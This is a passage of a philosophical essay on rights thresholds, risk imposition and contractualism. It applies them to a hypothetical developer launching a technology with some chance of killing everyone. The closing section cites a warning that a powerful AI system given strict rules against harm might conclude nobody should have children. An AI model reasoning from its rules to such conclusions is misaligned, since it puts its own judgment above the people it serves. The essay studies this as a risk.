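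The two views can disagree about the launch. Suppose a rival is about to switch on a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the developer can prevent this only by first launching one with a 5% chance. If exposing people to such a risk violates their rights, the utilitarian of rights tells the developer to launch, because that halves the expected number of deaths, while Nozick's constraint forbids it. Under the constraint, the developer may try to stop the rival, but not by imposing a smaller risk of the same kind on everyone.

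Nozick's reason was that people are separate. Rumbold (2018) explains in *Towards a More Particularist View of Rights' Stringency* that Nozick thought using one person for the benefit of others ignores the fact that he has only his own life. The others gain, but nothing compensates him for his loss. Nozick can also reply to the complaint that two violations must be worse than one by saying that wrongs to different people do not add up to a bigger wrong, because nobody suffers the bigger wrong.

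The reply rules out counting numbers even when no one is used as a means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone who refuses to add up losses has no reason to turn a runaway trolley away from five people towards one. Worse, if the trolley is already heading for the one, they have no reason not to turn it towards the five. Most people who believe in constraints want numbers to count in such cases, and they still have to explain why numbers stop counting when saving more people would require using someone as a means.

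In a footnote, Nozick himself asked whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and he said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Rumbold reads this as an admission that some disasters would justify infringing a right. Such an exception would not help the developer much, because without a launch everybody lives another 40 years, which is hardly a catastrophe. It would more naturally support someone who infringed rights to prevent a launch.

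The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin compared rights to trumps, which beat cards of other suits. In Rumbold's account, his main point was that a right must prevail over at least some collective goals. Someone who claims to believe in free speech but thinks it must give way whenever it inconveniences the public believes only in the public's convenience. Dworkin also wanted to exclude some benefits from the calculation. A utilitarian who counts everyone's preferences has to count a Nazi's preference that Jews should have less, but a right to equal concern forbids this. If part of the benefit of mass surveillance were the majority's satisfaction at seeing a disliked minority watched, Dworkin would give that part no weight, whatever the value of k.

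Thomson thought that Nozick's "side-constraints" and Dworkin's "trumps" make rights look too much alike. She could not believe that either philosopher would forbid kicking a man in the shin to save four lives, or deny that the kick infringes his claim. She suggested that rights are at most "more or less high cards" or "more or less spongy side-constraints".

### Thomson's account of how claims give way

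Thomson starts from the Tradeoff Idea and revises it to compare the gain to the people who benefit with the loss to the claim's holder in particular. How much larger the gain must be depends on how stringent the claim is, which depends on how much worse off the infringement would make the holder. Most people's claim against being kicked in the shin is weak. But if a man has a disease that makes any kick fatal, his claim against being kicked is as stringent as his claim against being killed.

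Someone who has a claim against a result also has a claim against the acts that would produce it. Normally, nobody has a claim that Thomson not press her own doorbell. But Nicholas has a very stringent claim that she not press it if somebody has wired it to a battery so that pressing it will kill him. Similarly, a developer who owns the switch and the building it stands in is not at liberty to flick the switch if doing so will kill people.

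Thomson argues that those who would miss 20 extra years if nobody launched do not have an equally strong claim on the other side. Suppose a patient who needs a heart had a claim that the surgeon save him. He will die without it, so his claim would be just as stringent as the healthy patient's claim not to be killed, and the surgeon could fairly toss a coin between them. Since the surgeon may not do that, the sick patient has no such claim. His need is still a reason to help him, and often a decisive one. This would explain why k is above 1, since the benefits are being weighed against harms that people have a claim not to suffer.

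The argument assumes that a claim's stringency depends only on how bad things get for the claim holder. Someone who believes people have a claim to be saved could reply that claims to be helped are weaker than claims against harm, even when the loss is the same. But that reply also supports leaving the switch alone.

Thomson then defends a much stricter principle, the High-Threshold Thesis. A person may infringe a claim only if at least one beneficiary would gain so much that *his* gain alone would justify it. So nobody may kill one person to save a billion, because saving any one of the billion would not justify the killing. Thomson calls such a claim maximally stringent, and she thinks the claims against being blinded or losing one's legs are maximally stringent too. She suggests that readers who feel nervous about very large numbers really feel that the victim ought to volunteer. That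 would not entitle anyone to force him, just as the Red Cross is not entitled to take blood from people who ought to give it.

This explanation is inadequate because many people would think it permissible to kill one person to save a billion even if he had no duty to volunteer. Thomson knew the thesis would not persuade everyone, and she based none of her later arguments on it.

To allow for uncertainty, she defines an advantage as the increase in someone's probability of getting a good multiplied by how good it would be. If kicking a man will very probably save another person's life, the kick may be permissible even if the other person dies anyway. She restates the High-Threshold Thesis in terms of advantages. At p = 10%, launching gives each person an advantage of 18 years, and not launching gives each an advantage of 4 years. Other people's gains may not be added to the 18 years.

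This restriction matters even to people who reject the thesis. Without a rule like it, a developer could take each person in turn, weigh her expected loss of 4 years against the 18 years that every other person on Earth stands to gain, and conclude that the launch passes with k in the billions. The calculation with k is useful only if it compares one person's losses with the same person's gains, or everybody's losses with everybody's gains.

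### A fixed amount, a multiple, or both

Zamir and Medina, in *Law, Economics, and Morality*, propose to make the threshold view precise enough for lawyers and economists to use. They would decide whether an act may infringe a constraint by means of a mathematical threshold function. With B for the benefit, H for the harm and K for a fixed amount, the simplest possibilities are

B − H ≥ K

B ≥ k × H

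B − k × H ≥ K

The first formula requires the benefit to exceed the harm by a fixed amount. It can forbid killing one person to save fewer than fifty, but it permits too much when the numbers are larger. If a state may kill one to save fifty, it may also kill 1,000 to save 1,049. The second formula requires the benefit to be a fixed multiple of the harm, so a state that kills 1,000 would have to save 50,000. However, it permits too much when the stakes are very small, such as pricking one person with a pin to spare fifty others a pinprick. The third formula avoids both results.

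Suppose the fixed amount K is 10 years per person for the launch. With that requirement alone, p may be as high as 16.7%. If the multiple k is also 10, the limit falls to 2.4%, about half of what the multiple alone would allow. But if K is a single amount for the whole world, such as fifty lives, it makes no practical difference when billions of people stand to gain. For very large technologies, nearly all of the limit on risk therefore has to come from the multiple or from a fixed amount per person.

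### What the calculation leaves out

Passing the test is not enough to justify the launch. Thomson points out that even a large benefit does not justify infringing a weak claim if the same benefit can be produced without infringing any claim. The developer could ask people for their consent, or could spend five years making the system safer. Suppose the five years of work would reduce p from 4% to 1%. With k at 10, launching today at 4% would pass the test, but people who can wait five years for a much safer system would have a strong complaint against a developer who launched now.

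The formula also assumes that p is known. Thomson distinguishes the probability of a result from a person's estimate of it, and thinks only the probability affects what is permissible. In her example, a father carefully considers what to do about his baby's fever, concludes that he ought to starve it, and the baby dies. He may not be to blame, but he still ought not to have done it. Similarly, a developer who honestly but wrongly puts p at 0.1% may not be to blame for going ahead, but may still have acted impermissibly.

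People who have only estimates to work with should at least allow for the chance that their estimate is wrong. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in an analysis that puts p at 0.1%, but thinks that p would be 20% if the analysis is mistaken. Then the overall chance of failure is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%

and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. This is more than twice the limit for k = 100. To show that a new technology meets such a limit, a developer would need to be much more than 95% confident in the safety analysis, or have a second line of defence in case it fails.

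It is also unclear whether the benefit is of the right kind. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the threshold view as the view that good results can justify a prohibited act, especially if they avert something horrible rather than merely make people quite well off. A vaccine that prevents deaths in an epidemic clearly averts something horrible. Twenty extra years at the end of a life of normal length are harder to classify. The developer can say that these years prevent deaths that would otherwise come in 40 years, but by that reasoning any extension of life averts something horrible, however long people have already lived.

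Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, objects to the multiplication itself. He argues that a choice under risk differs in kind from a choice under certainty, because different actions are open to a person who cannot know what is in her power. The developer, for instance, can only *try* to give everyone 20 years, by an act that may kill them all. People who believe in constraints on actions rather than outcomes have reason to ask whether that act is permissible before they multiply anything. But once they allow some risky acts and forbid others, they still need to explain how likely a harm has to be to make an act wrong.

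### Is this only consequentialism with weights?

A formula that multiplies harm by k closely resembles consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the wrong may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to harm the agent causes. The philosopher Saul Smilansky thinks that someone who applies constraints below a threshold and counts consequences above it is a pluralist, and should not claim to have a theory of duty. The name matters little, but if the threshold is only a matter of weights, people seem to lose their rights once the benefit passes it and become a resource for saving others, which is what rights were supposed to prevent.

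Johnson (2019), in *How Deontologists Can Be Moderate (and Why They Should Be)*, replies that the constraint still applies above the threshold. She compares a rich woman who saves 10,000 people by giving away a million dollars with a man who saves a net 10,000 by killing a bystander, because somebody has put a bomb's detonator inside the bystander's body. Suppose morality requires both acts. The woman can be proud and cheerful about hers, but if the man felt the same way, we would think something was wrong with him. He ought to feel what the philosopher Stephen de Wijze calls tragic remorse, a mix of guilt, anguish and the knowledge that he had to act.

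This is convincing about the man's character, but a consequentialist can also explain his emotion. Killing is nearly always harmful, so it is good for people to be deeply reluctant to kill, and someone with that reluctance will feel terrible even when killing is right. The emotion therefore does not show that a constraint is still in force.

Johnson's second argument is more ambitious and starts from respect for persons, which she thinks includes acknowledging everyone our choices affect. To acknowledge someone sincerely, we must allow that he would change our decision in at least some situation. An absolutist who learns that he can save 10,001 people only by killing one has already decided, so on her view he only pretends to consider the 10,001. But the absolutist can reply that those people do affect his decision whenever he can save them without killing anyone. To rule out this reply,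 Johnson has to require that they could affect it even when saving them would violate a constraint, which absolutists deny. Her argument shows why someone who cares about dignity, and not just total welfare, might accept a threshold, but an absolutist can still reject one. Johnson also leaves open where the threshold lies.

### Choosing the number

Many philosophers think any particular threshold would be arbitrary. *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology* (Cook, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Anthony Ellis, in which terrorists have hijacked a plane with 400 people on board and will blow it up unless you murder somebody. Murdering one person to save one is clearly wrong, and people who believe in thresholds will probably say that murdering one to save 400 is permissible. So on their view, the act becomes permissible at some number in between. Thomas Nagel suggested, as an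 illustration, that it might take fifty deaths to override the prohibition on murder. Nobody can explain why it should be fifty and not forty-nine. Ellis thinks this is because there is no common measure of how wrong a murder is in itself and how good its results are.

Cook answers by replacing the sharp line with a range, so that murdering one person might be wrong if it saves fewer than fifty, optional between fifty and a hundred, and required above that. He proposes to find the range by consulting people's considered moral intuitions, roughly as a democracy consults its voters. Using a range is of limited help, because Ellis's question applies to both of its edges. Consulting intuitions does give us a procedure, but Cook leaves out those of convinced absolutists and act consequentialists because, he says, they do not reflect common sense. Excluding the people with the highest and lowest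 thresholds is bound to produce a moderate one. Ellis adds that even if everyone agreed on fifty, the agreement would be a mystery unless somebody could give a reason for it.

Cook reports that Samantha Brennan, who wrote about thresholds for rights in 1995, drew on common-sense intuitions but, like Thomson, placed strong limits on what can count towards overriding a right. Such limits might be easier to justify than an exact number, since we can explain why curing a headache should never help to justify a killing. Cook thinks that they fail to answer Ellis, and he is right that they leave open how many deaths must be at stake before a right gives way.

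It may not matter much that nobody can defend setting k at fifty rather than forty-nine, since plenty of men are bald even though no particular number of hairs separates them from men who aren't. But the uncertainty about k is much larger than that. Reasonable people who agree that rights are strong but not absolute might put k anywhere from 10 to 1,000, which changes the highest acceptable risk for the launch by a factor of nearly a hundred. The threshold view by itself rules out a launch with a 30% risk and permits one with a risk of one in a million. It doesn't settle whether many of the risks in between are acceptable, including some that a developer might actually claim to have achieved.

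### Just below the line

Larry Alexander devised several puzzles to show that thresholds lead to strange results even if we know where they are. All assume that police may torture an innocent person if this is necessary to save at least 100 lives. In the first, as Cook relates it, a terrorist has hidden 100 hostages with bombs. The police torture his innocent mother on live television until he offers to talk, but he tells them where only one hostage is. That leaves 99 in danger, so the police apparently have to stop, even though they have now tortured a woman to save one person, which the threshold was supposed to forbid.

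Cook replies that the police should continue, because the torture is a single process that will save 100 people in all. But a second police force, which has not tortured anyone yet, might face a terrorist with 99 hostages. It could save as many people as the first force still can, and by the same means. Cook has to tell the second force not to start and the first to continue, although the only difference is that the first has already made the woman suffer.

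In the second puzzle there are 99 hostages from the start. The police trick a man in a wheelchair into moving close to the bomb, which raises the number in danger to 100 and makes the torture permissible. Everyone survives, including the man, who might otherwise have been injured by the blast. Cook condemns the trick because it uses the man as a means to torturing somebody else. That seems right, but he agrees that after the trick the police may torture the mother, so they gain a permission by doing wrong. A developer could do something similar by abandoning safer medical research, so that more lives depend on the launch.

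In the third puzzle, the police torture the terrorist's brother and sister together to save 100 people, because they are not sure that torturing one would be enough. The threshold allows one victim for every 100 lives saved, so the police violate the rights of one sibling, but nothing determines which one. It would be more sensible to say that they violate the rights of both, since neither sibling's torture was permissible as part of that plan.

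Utilitarians also have a line, at one life for one life. In a case that just fails to meet their condition, killing one person would save only one, so refraining makes the world no worse. At Alexander's line, by contrast, one hostage fewer means that the police must let 99 people die. Every view with a high k has this consequence, and making the line vague only spreads the problem over a range of cases. People who believe in rights should probably accept this consequence. They already think that a surgeon must let five patients die rather than kill one person to save them, so they cannot object to a view merely because it sometimes forbids the act with the better result.

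### A minute for everyone

Suppose that a new technology will kill one person with 40 years left to live and save a billion other people one minute each. A billion minutes is about 1,900 years, or 48 times what the victim loses, so a calculation in years would permit the killing with k as high as 47. Hardly anyone would accept this. Thomson says that no view permits killing a person to save billions from a minor headache. An act consequentialist who adds up pleasures and pains might have to disagree, but many would see that as a reason to doubt the theory.

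The High-Threshold Thesis avoids this result by not adding up benefits at all, but that means it doesn't add up lives either. Many philosophers therefore prefer limited aggregation. On this view, as Liao and Lim (2024) describe it in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, we should sometimes satisfy the largest total of competing claims, depending on how strong the claims are. For example, enough lost limbs might outweigh a death, but no number of liver spots would. Liao and Lim defend a version that relies on a threshold.

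Limited aggregation has trouble with series of small steps. It seems better that one person should die than that a thousand should lose both legs, and better that one should lose both legs than that a thousand should lose a foot. If we continue through broken arms and sprained wrists to headaches, multiplying the number of victims each time, it follows that one death is better than some enormous number of headaches. To avoid this conclusion, a defender of limited aggregation has to reject one of the comparisons, although each looks reasonable by itself. This is the problem of the arbitrary threshold again, but now the threshold is between kinds of harm.

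The problem does not arise for the ordinary launch, because 20 years of life is a large benefit for each person, but it does arise for many real arguments for technology. The case for a surveillance system may rest partly on shorter queues, and the case for a new AI product on saving many users a little time. If either technology might also kill people or deprive them of their freedom, then under limited aggregation these conveniences may not count. Anyone who relies on them should first show how much of the total benefit would remain if only serious benefits counted.

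### Different rights, different multiples

Rumbold thinks philosophers have been wrong to look for a degree of strength that belongs to rights as such. By informal custom, a reader in the British Library can reserve a desk by putting her books on it, and other readers then have a duty to her not to take it. Almost any decent reason would justify moving the books, but she still has a right, because it would be wrong to move them without one. So we can't infer from something's being a right that it can withstand strong competing reasons, or even any at all.

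Dworkin would reply that there is no point in recognising a right that collective goals always defeat. Rumbold answers that such a right still determines what we should do when nothing weighs against it, and still explains what people lose when something does. He seems to be right. The disagreement has little effect on the right not to be killed, which is strong on either view, but it matters for weaker or less familiar rights. Someone who argues that people have a right not to have a machine record their movements, or a right to jobs that a machine could do, has not yet given a reason to think that the right outweighs a large public benefit.

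Rumbold's view also affects the variant of the launch in which everyone survives but loses control of the world. The right at stake is then a right to self-government, and its multiple might be higher or lower than the one for killing. On Thomson's measure, the multiple depends on how much worse off people would be without any control over their lives, so someone who thinks a comfortable life under a benevolent machine would be quite good will set it low. Others think such a life would wrong people however pleasant it was, and no value of k can express that while the harm is counted in years.

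## Does exposing people to a risk infringe their rights?

Multiplying a harm by its probability and then by k assumes that even a chance of death counts against somebody's rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick admitted that risky actions are a serious problem for anyone who believes in natural rights. If killing a man violates his rights, they must say how small a chance of killing him would also violate them.

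If any chance of harm is enough to infringe someone's rights, nobody may even drive to the shops. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. But if rights protect people only against actual harm, people may gamble with each other's lives and wrong nobody as long as they are lucky. Suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger. Five times out of six, the gun only clicks and the neighbour never finds out. This view implies that in those cases the man has not infringed the neighbour's rights.

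Hardly anyone believes that. Martin Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that the man could not defend himself by saying how much he enjoyed it. A passer-by could have used force to stop him, and a court could punish him severely. These are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right. They are all absent when a person makes toast, although there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that the toaster will start a fire and kill the same neighbour.

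At p = 10%, launching is like pointing a revolver with one bullet in ten chambers at everyone on Earth, including the developer himself, and pulling the trigger. Unlike in ordinary Russian roulette, everyone gets 20 more years if the chamber is empty.

### A limit on risk

The obvious compromise is that people have a right against high risks but not against low ones. Nozick considered a version in which the limit depends on the expected harm, so that a smaller chance is enough to violate a right when the harm is worse, but he could not find a principled place to set the limit. Believers in natural rights recognise no minimum for certain harms, since they hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $10,000 car is also an expected loss of one penny. If that risk is too small to violate the car owner's rights, it is hard to see why stealing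 a penny is not.

Even a well-chosen limit gives strange results. Suppose the limit is one in 500,000, and the man with the revolver first picks his gun at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet. The chance that he kills his neighbour is now one in 600,000, which is within the limit. But Smith thinks the man is still not permitted to do this for fun, and that others may use force to stop him.

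Smith also discusses a case from the philosopher David McCarthy. A landowner wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond he shares with one neighbour, the neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harmful exposure. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. If the limit lies between these two figures, only dumping it in the pond infringes anyone's rights, so the landowner should apparently choose the river. Yet if the risks are independent, dumping it in the river has about a 63% chance of harming at least one person. Huemer's soldier, who had to destroy a city rather than shoot one man, was in the same position.

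Smith proposes that we have a right against acts that could harm us without anything abnormal happening, however improbable the harm. If the gun goes off, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal as any other. If making toast leads to a death, people will ask what went wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty or why nobody put out the fire. Smith's proposal therefore distinguishes Russian roulette from making toast, however many revolvers are involved. It also handles the river case, because if it would be normal for someone downstream to be harmed, there is some particular person for whom being harmed would be normal.

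But some everyday risks work like lotteries too. Regulators usually assume that even a tiny dose of radiation has some chance of causing cancer. If so, a hospital whose X-ray room leaks a minute amount into the street could make a passer-by ill without anything abnormal happening, and Smith's test would put it in the same category as the man with the revolvers. The test could also be too lenient, because a meltdown at a badly run nuclear plant always has some special explanation, such as a broken pump. Smith suggests that people might have a second right, against highly probable harms, which would cover the plant, but then someone would have to choose a probability limit after all.

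It isn't clear what the test implies for the launch. A developer who barely understands his system has no reason to regard failure as less normal than success. One who has tested every part could say that failure would need an explanation, even if he still puts p at 10%. It would be odd if people's rights depended on which developer launched the system when the danger to those people was the same.

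### A right that breakfast can outweigh

In her essay *Imposing Risks*, Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, kills her neighbour. She says that she ought not to have caused his death, but that it was permissible for her to turn on the stove. On this view, people may cook and the neighbour still has a right not to be killed. But she caused his death by turning on the stove, so it is hard to see how one was permissible and the other wasn't. Perhaps she infringed his right without being at fault, and owes his family something. That would explain the stove case, but it doesn't explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone when the gun doesn't fire, since nobody is killed.

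McCarthy accepts that any risk, even from a toaster, infringes the rights of the people exposed to it. His view doesn't forbid all risky actions, because he denies that rights are absolute. Just as the backpacker may break into the cabin, people may expose each other to risks when the reasons are strong enough. His view also gives the right answer about the chemical, because putting it in the river infringes a million people's rights and putting it in the pond infringes only one person's.

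Huemer proposes that a right's weight shrinks with the probability of harm. If so, a one-in-a-billion chance of death gives the neighbour only a billionth of a very strong claim, which someone's wish for toast can outweigh. This weakens the usual objection that a right is hardly worth having if it gives way to so small a benefit, as does the fact that the reader's right to her desk in Rumbold's library gives way just as easily.

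A harder problem for McCarthy is that with enough revolvers, Russian roulette becomes safer than making toast. He says roulette is still wrong because the man with the revolver intends to expose his neighbour to a risk, while someone making toast only foresees the risk. Smith gives two counterexamples. In one, a man's toaster is broken, and somebody offers him toast if he will play low-risk roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but he still may not accept. In the other, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster purely to put his neighbour in a tiny amount of danger. He is malicious, but nobody may break his fingers to stop him. These cases show that intention does not explain why roulette is wrong. McCarthy could still question the judgement about roulette. If the chance of death is one in a trillion, it is doubtful that a passer-by may shoot the man to prevent it,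 and people who think the passer-by may do so may be picturing an ordinary revolver.

On McCarthy's view, the launch infringes the rights of everyone on Earth, whatever p is. Each person therefore has a complaint against the developer, but the view leaves open whether 20 more years can outweigh that complaint.

### Paying for risks

If exposing someone to a risk infringes their rights, the person responsible may owe compensation even when no harm results. McCarthy thinks so, and Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his theory as a promising account of why people are liable for negligence. Nozick had earlier noted that a society can ban a risky act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone he harms, or allow it if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. He thought the third option the fairest, but working out who owed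 what to whom for every car journey would be enormously expensive.

He also described how people could benefit in advance from compensation for their own deaths, by selling a company the right to collect it if someone killed them. Even this would not work for the launch, because a failure would kill the company's owners too.

Nozick also applied the idea of compensation to bans. If the state forbids someone with epilepsy to drive because he is more dangerous than other drivers, he loses something important to nearly everyone's life, and the people made safer by the ban should help with his taxi fares. But nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, or a manufacturer for stopping it from using an unusually dangerous process. By this reasoning, the public would owe the developer nothing for preventing the launch.

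### Is a risk itself a harm?

Some philosophers would say that playing Russian roulette on the neighbour is wrong because it harms the neighbour even if the gun doesn't fire. Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that people have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so imposing a risk on them makes them worse off.

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* (Rowe, 2021) gives the best reply. Beth points a gun at Adam, who is sitting happily on a park bench, and connects it to a bingo machine with twenty balls. The gun will fire if ball 13 comes out. If the risk harms Adam, it must do so at some point. There is no risk before Beth starts the machine or after a ball has come out, so the risk could only harm him while the balls are tumbling. Suppose that someone who cares only about Adam's interests can predict perfectly that a ball other than 13 will come out. She would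 pay nothing to have the machine switched off, so the tumbling balls do not make him worse off.

Finkelstein could answer that nobody can predict such things. But then the risk is just a matter of what people don't know, and Rowe argues that Beth's uncertainty cannot damage Adam's interests, because it exists only in her mind. People pay to reduce risks to themselves, but they do so to avoid the harm. If the risk were a further harm, someone who died playing Russian roulette would suffer two harms, the death and the risk of it.

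The legal philosopher John Oberdiek bases his account on autonomy, which requires a person to have enough acceptable options. If Beth sets a trap on one of several paths, Adam can no longer walk down it safely, even if he never chooses that path or hears about the trap. Rowe objects that a risk that exists only in Beth's mind doesn't remove any of Adam's options, as the trap does. If she points a gun at Adam without knowing it is loaded with a blank, she is behaving terribly, but his options don't change.

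Oberdiek's idea is more persuasive for lasting dangers, such as a leaking dam above a village. The villagers cannot plan a life there as they could before. The idea explains less about the launch, which either kills everyone at once or gives them 20 more years in which to make choices. People never have to live with fewer safe options. They might still object that the developer had power over whether they lived, but that complaint is about domination and would apply even if he never went ahead with the launch.

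The remaining view is that only the resulting harm wrongs anyone. It has some support in law. According to *Unrealized Torts* (2002), an article on people who sue over an increased risk of injury, negligence law imposes a duty not to injure others carelessly, but no separate duty to avoid creating risks. A defender of this view can still call the man with the revolver reckless and want him in prison. But if the neighbour found out the next day, he would surely think the man had wronged him in particular. And if only harm wrongs people, a developer who launches at p = 10% has a 90% chance of wronging nobody, and if the harm does occur, everyone who could complain will be dead.

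But someone can wrong a person without harming him. If a stranger lets himself into an empty house, sits there for an hour and leaves everything as he found it, he has infringed the owner's rights. Rowe accepts that people who impose risks may wrong others, and denies only that the risk is a harm. So people can have a claim against others risking their lives, whether or not the risk itself harms them.

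### Taking turns

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the claim that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed by others to a risk of damage to health or property (quoted in Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*). He calls the question of when this right gives way the exemption problem. On his approach, whoever creates a risk has to justify it to each person exposed, and it is not enough to show that the total benefits are greater than the total harms.

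Hansson proposes that the right not to be exposed to risk is overridden only if the exposure belongs to a fair social practice of risk-taking that also benefits the person exposed. For example, other drivers put a woman at risk, but she may put them at similar risk, and all of them can get to work. People can also exchange risks from different activities. She might accept the danger from a neighbour's lorry because he accepts the danger from her factory. But nobody may play Russian roulette on her, because she gets nothing from a practice that allows it.

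The American legal scholar Charles Fried had earlier suggested something similar, which Nozick called a risk pool. People would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, because each would prefer this freedom to a total ban. Nozick objected that some children die from other people's risks before they are old enough to take any of their own. Every adult once faced the same danger as a child, but that doesn't help these children much. Hansson's condition has the same difficulty, unless a child's share of the benefits, such as food that arrives by lorry, is large enough. Some adults may also live without cars or electricity and gain very little from the risks around them. If so, either their neighbours infringe their rights every day, or the advantage that Hansson's condition requires need not be very large.

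The launch seems to meet part of Hansson's condition. At p = 10%, everyone faces the same risk and has an expected gain of 14 years. The benefits would be less equal if the risk were higher and people's ages differed. At p = 25%, someone with 10 years left would on average gain 12.5 years, while a child with 80 years left would on average lose 5.

The launch does worse on the requirement of a social practice. Drivers all endanger each other, but only the developer can launch. If others could do the same, the practice would not last long. Humanity would have a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten launches, each with an independent 10% chance of killing everyone. People who lose out from one ordinary risk can hope to gain from the next, but nobody would survive a failed launch to benefit from later ones.

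The developer might describe his work more broadly as technological innovation, a shared practice that has benefited nearly everyone for centuries. Nozick recognised that almost any act counts as normal under a broad enough description, which is a problem for his own principle about normal activities. Russian roulette, for example, counts as normal if it is described as playing a game. The sensible test is whether the benefits of the practice depend on allowing this particular kind of act. People could keep antibiotics, cars and most of what they like about innovation while forbidding anyone to take a 10% chance of killing everybody.

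An international body might come closer to meeting the condition if it set a strict limit on total risk, counted every launch towards that limit and shared the benefits. Each launch would then be part of a practice whose rules others had helped to make. A developer who acts alone now cannot appeal to such a practice.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is right if it can be justified to each person. They compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option, without adding together different people's complaints, and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

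When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists have to decide which complaints to compare. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the act, while ex post contractualists look at how people will fare in the end. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the difference with an example from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of three vaccines. The table adds a version of Vaccine 2 made in a single batch, which works for every child or for none.

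| Vaccine | Prospects of each child | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Certain to live, with one leg paralysed | No deaths, a million paralysed legs |
| 2, independent risks | 99.9% full health, 0.1% death | About 1,000 deaths |
| 2, single batch | 99.9% full health, 0.1% death | 99.9% chance of no deaths, 0.1% chance of a million |
| 3 | 999,000 certain of full health, 1,000 known children certain to die | Exactly 1,000 deaths |

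Take Vaccine 2 with independent risks first. Rüger supposes that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg 8, and death 0. For a child called Ann, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 and Vaccine 2 is worth

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Anyone who cared only about Ann, or only about any other single child, would choose Vaccine 2, so Frick, who judges by prospects, recommends it. Afterwards the government can tell even the parents of a child who died that it did what was best for that child. It could not say this if it had chosen Vaccine 3, because the 1,000 doomed children had nothing to gain from it.

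An ex post contractualist chooses Vaccine 1 because Vaccine 2 is practically certain to let some child die. That child loses 8 compared with living with a paralysed leg, while nobody loses more than 2 under Vaccine 1. Frick's reasoning is less attractive when the risk is higher, even if choosing Vaccine 1 may seem overcautious here. With Rüger's values, Vaccine 2 remains in each child's interest until its chance of failure reaches 20%. At 19%, judging by prospects means letting about 190,000 children die to save the others from a paralysed leg.

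Rüger's main objection to Frick is that his view makes too much depend on what people happen to know. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose where he shoots. He can shoot at one box, killing a woman called Zeta, or at the other 25, whose thicker glass will save the hostages but leave them disfigured, with a wellbeing of 9.5 out of 10. Contractualists say that you should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one. Shooting at it then gives each hostage a one-in-26 chance of death and an expected wellbeing of 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each an expected wellbeing of 9.52. Frick has to say that you should now let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger finds it incredible that opaque glass could make such a difference. A government that judges policies by people's prospects might also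 have a reason not to find out which children a vaccine will fail.

The single batch doesn't change any child's prospects, so an ex ante contractualist still chooses Vaccine 2. But there is now a 99.9% chance that no child dies and nobody has a strong complaint, which matters a great deal to an ex post contractualist. She could allow for this by multiplying the strongest complaint by the probability that anyone will have it. A dying child's complaint then counts for 0.001 × 8 = 0.008, against nearly 2 for a child whose leg is needlessly paralysed. She should therefore switch to Vaccine 2, even though it now has a 0.1% chance of killing all one million children.

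The same applies to the launch. If the developer's system had an independent 10% chance of killing each person, about 800 million people would die and the rest would gain 20 years. Each victim would lose 40 years, which is more than anybody gains, so an ex post contractualist would forbid the launch. But in the launch example, either everyone dies or nobody does. The strongest complaint against launching is then 10% of 40 years, or 4 years, and the strongest complaint against not launching is 90% of 20 years, or 18 years. So an ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by their probability has to forbid a launch that would leave more than seven billion people alive and allow one that might leave none. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases, and most people would think extinction much worse, partly because it also prevents future generations, but the contractualist can't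 count that loss because people who will never exist have no complaints.

She could give every possible complaint its full strength instead of discounting it. That would rule out the launch, but also driving, since somebody might die. Barbara Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that really refuse to add up harms work only for a few odd cases, and would forbid all action if people applied them to everyday risks. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a similar dilemma, in which objections based on actual outcomes make most public policy hard to justify, while objections based on expected outcomes make contractualism look much like ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

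Judging by prospects works better for the launch than for most risks. There is no outcome in which some people die for the benefit of others, so nobody can know who the victims will be, and Rüger's objection about the boxes does not apply. If p is low enough, a contractualist like Frick can tell every living person that the launch was in her interest. Consent raises the separate question of whether that answer is good enough when the developer could have asked her first.

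### Does the same right forbid having children?

Strong protection against risk may forbid more than its supporters intend. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, warns that a powerful AI system given strict moral rules against harming people might conclude that nobody should have children. The argument is that having a child causes someone to exist who will experience both pain and pleasure. If harms count for much more than benefits, an act that causes both is permissible only when the benefits are far greater. In a typical life they are not, so having children would be wrong.

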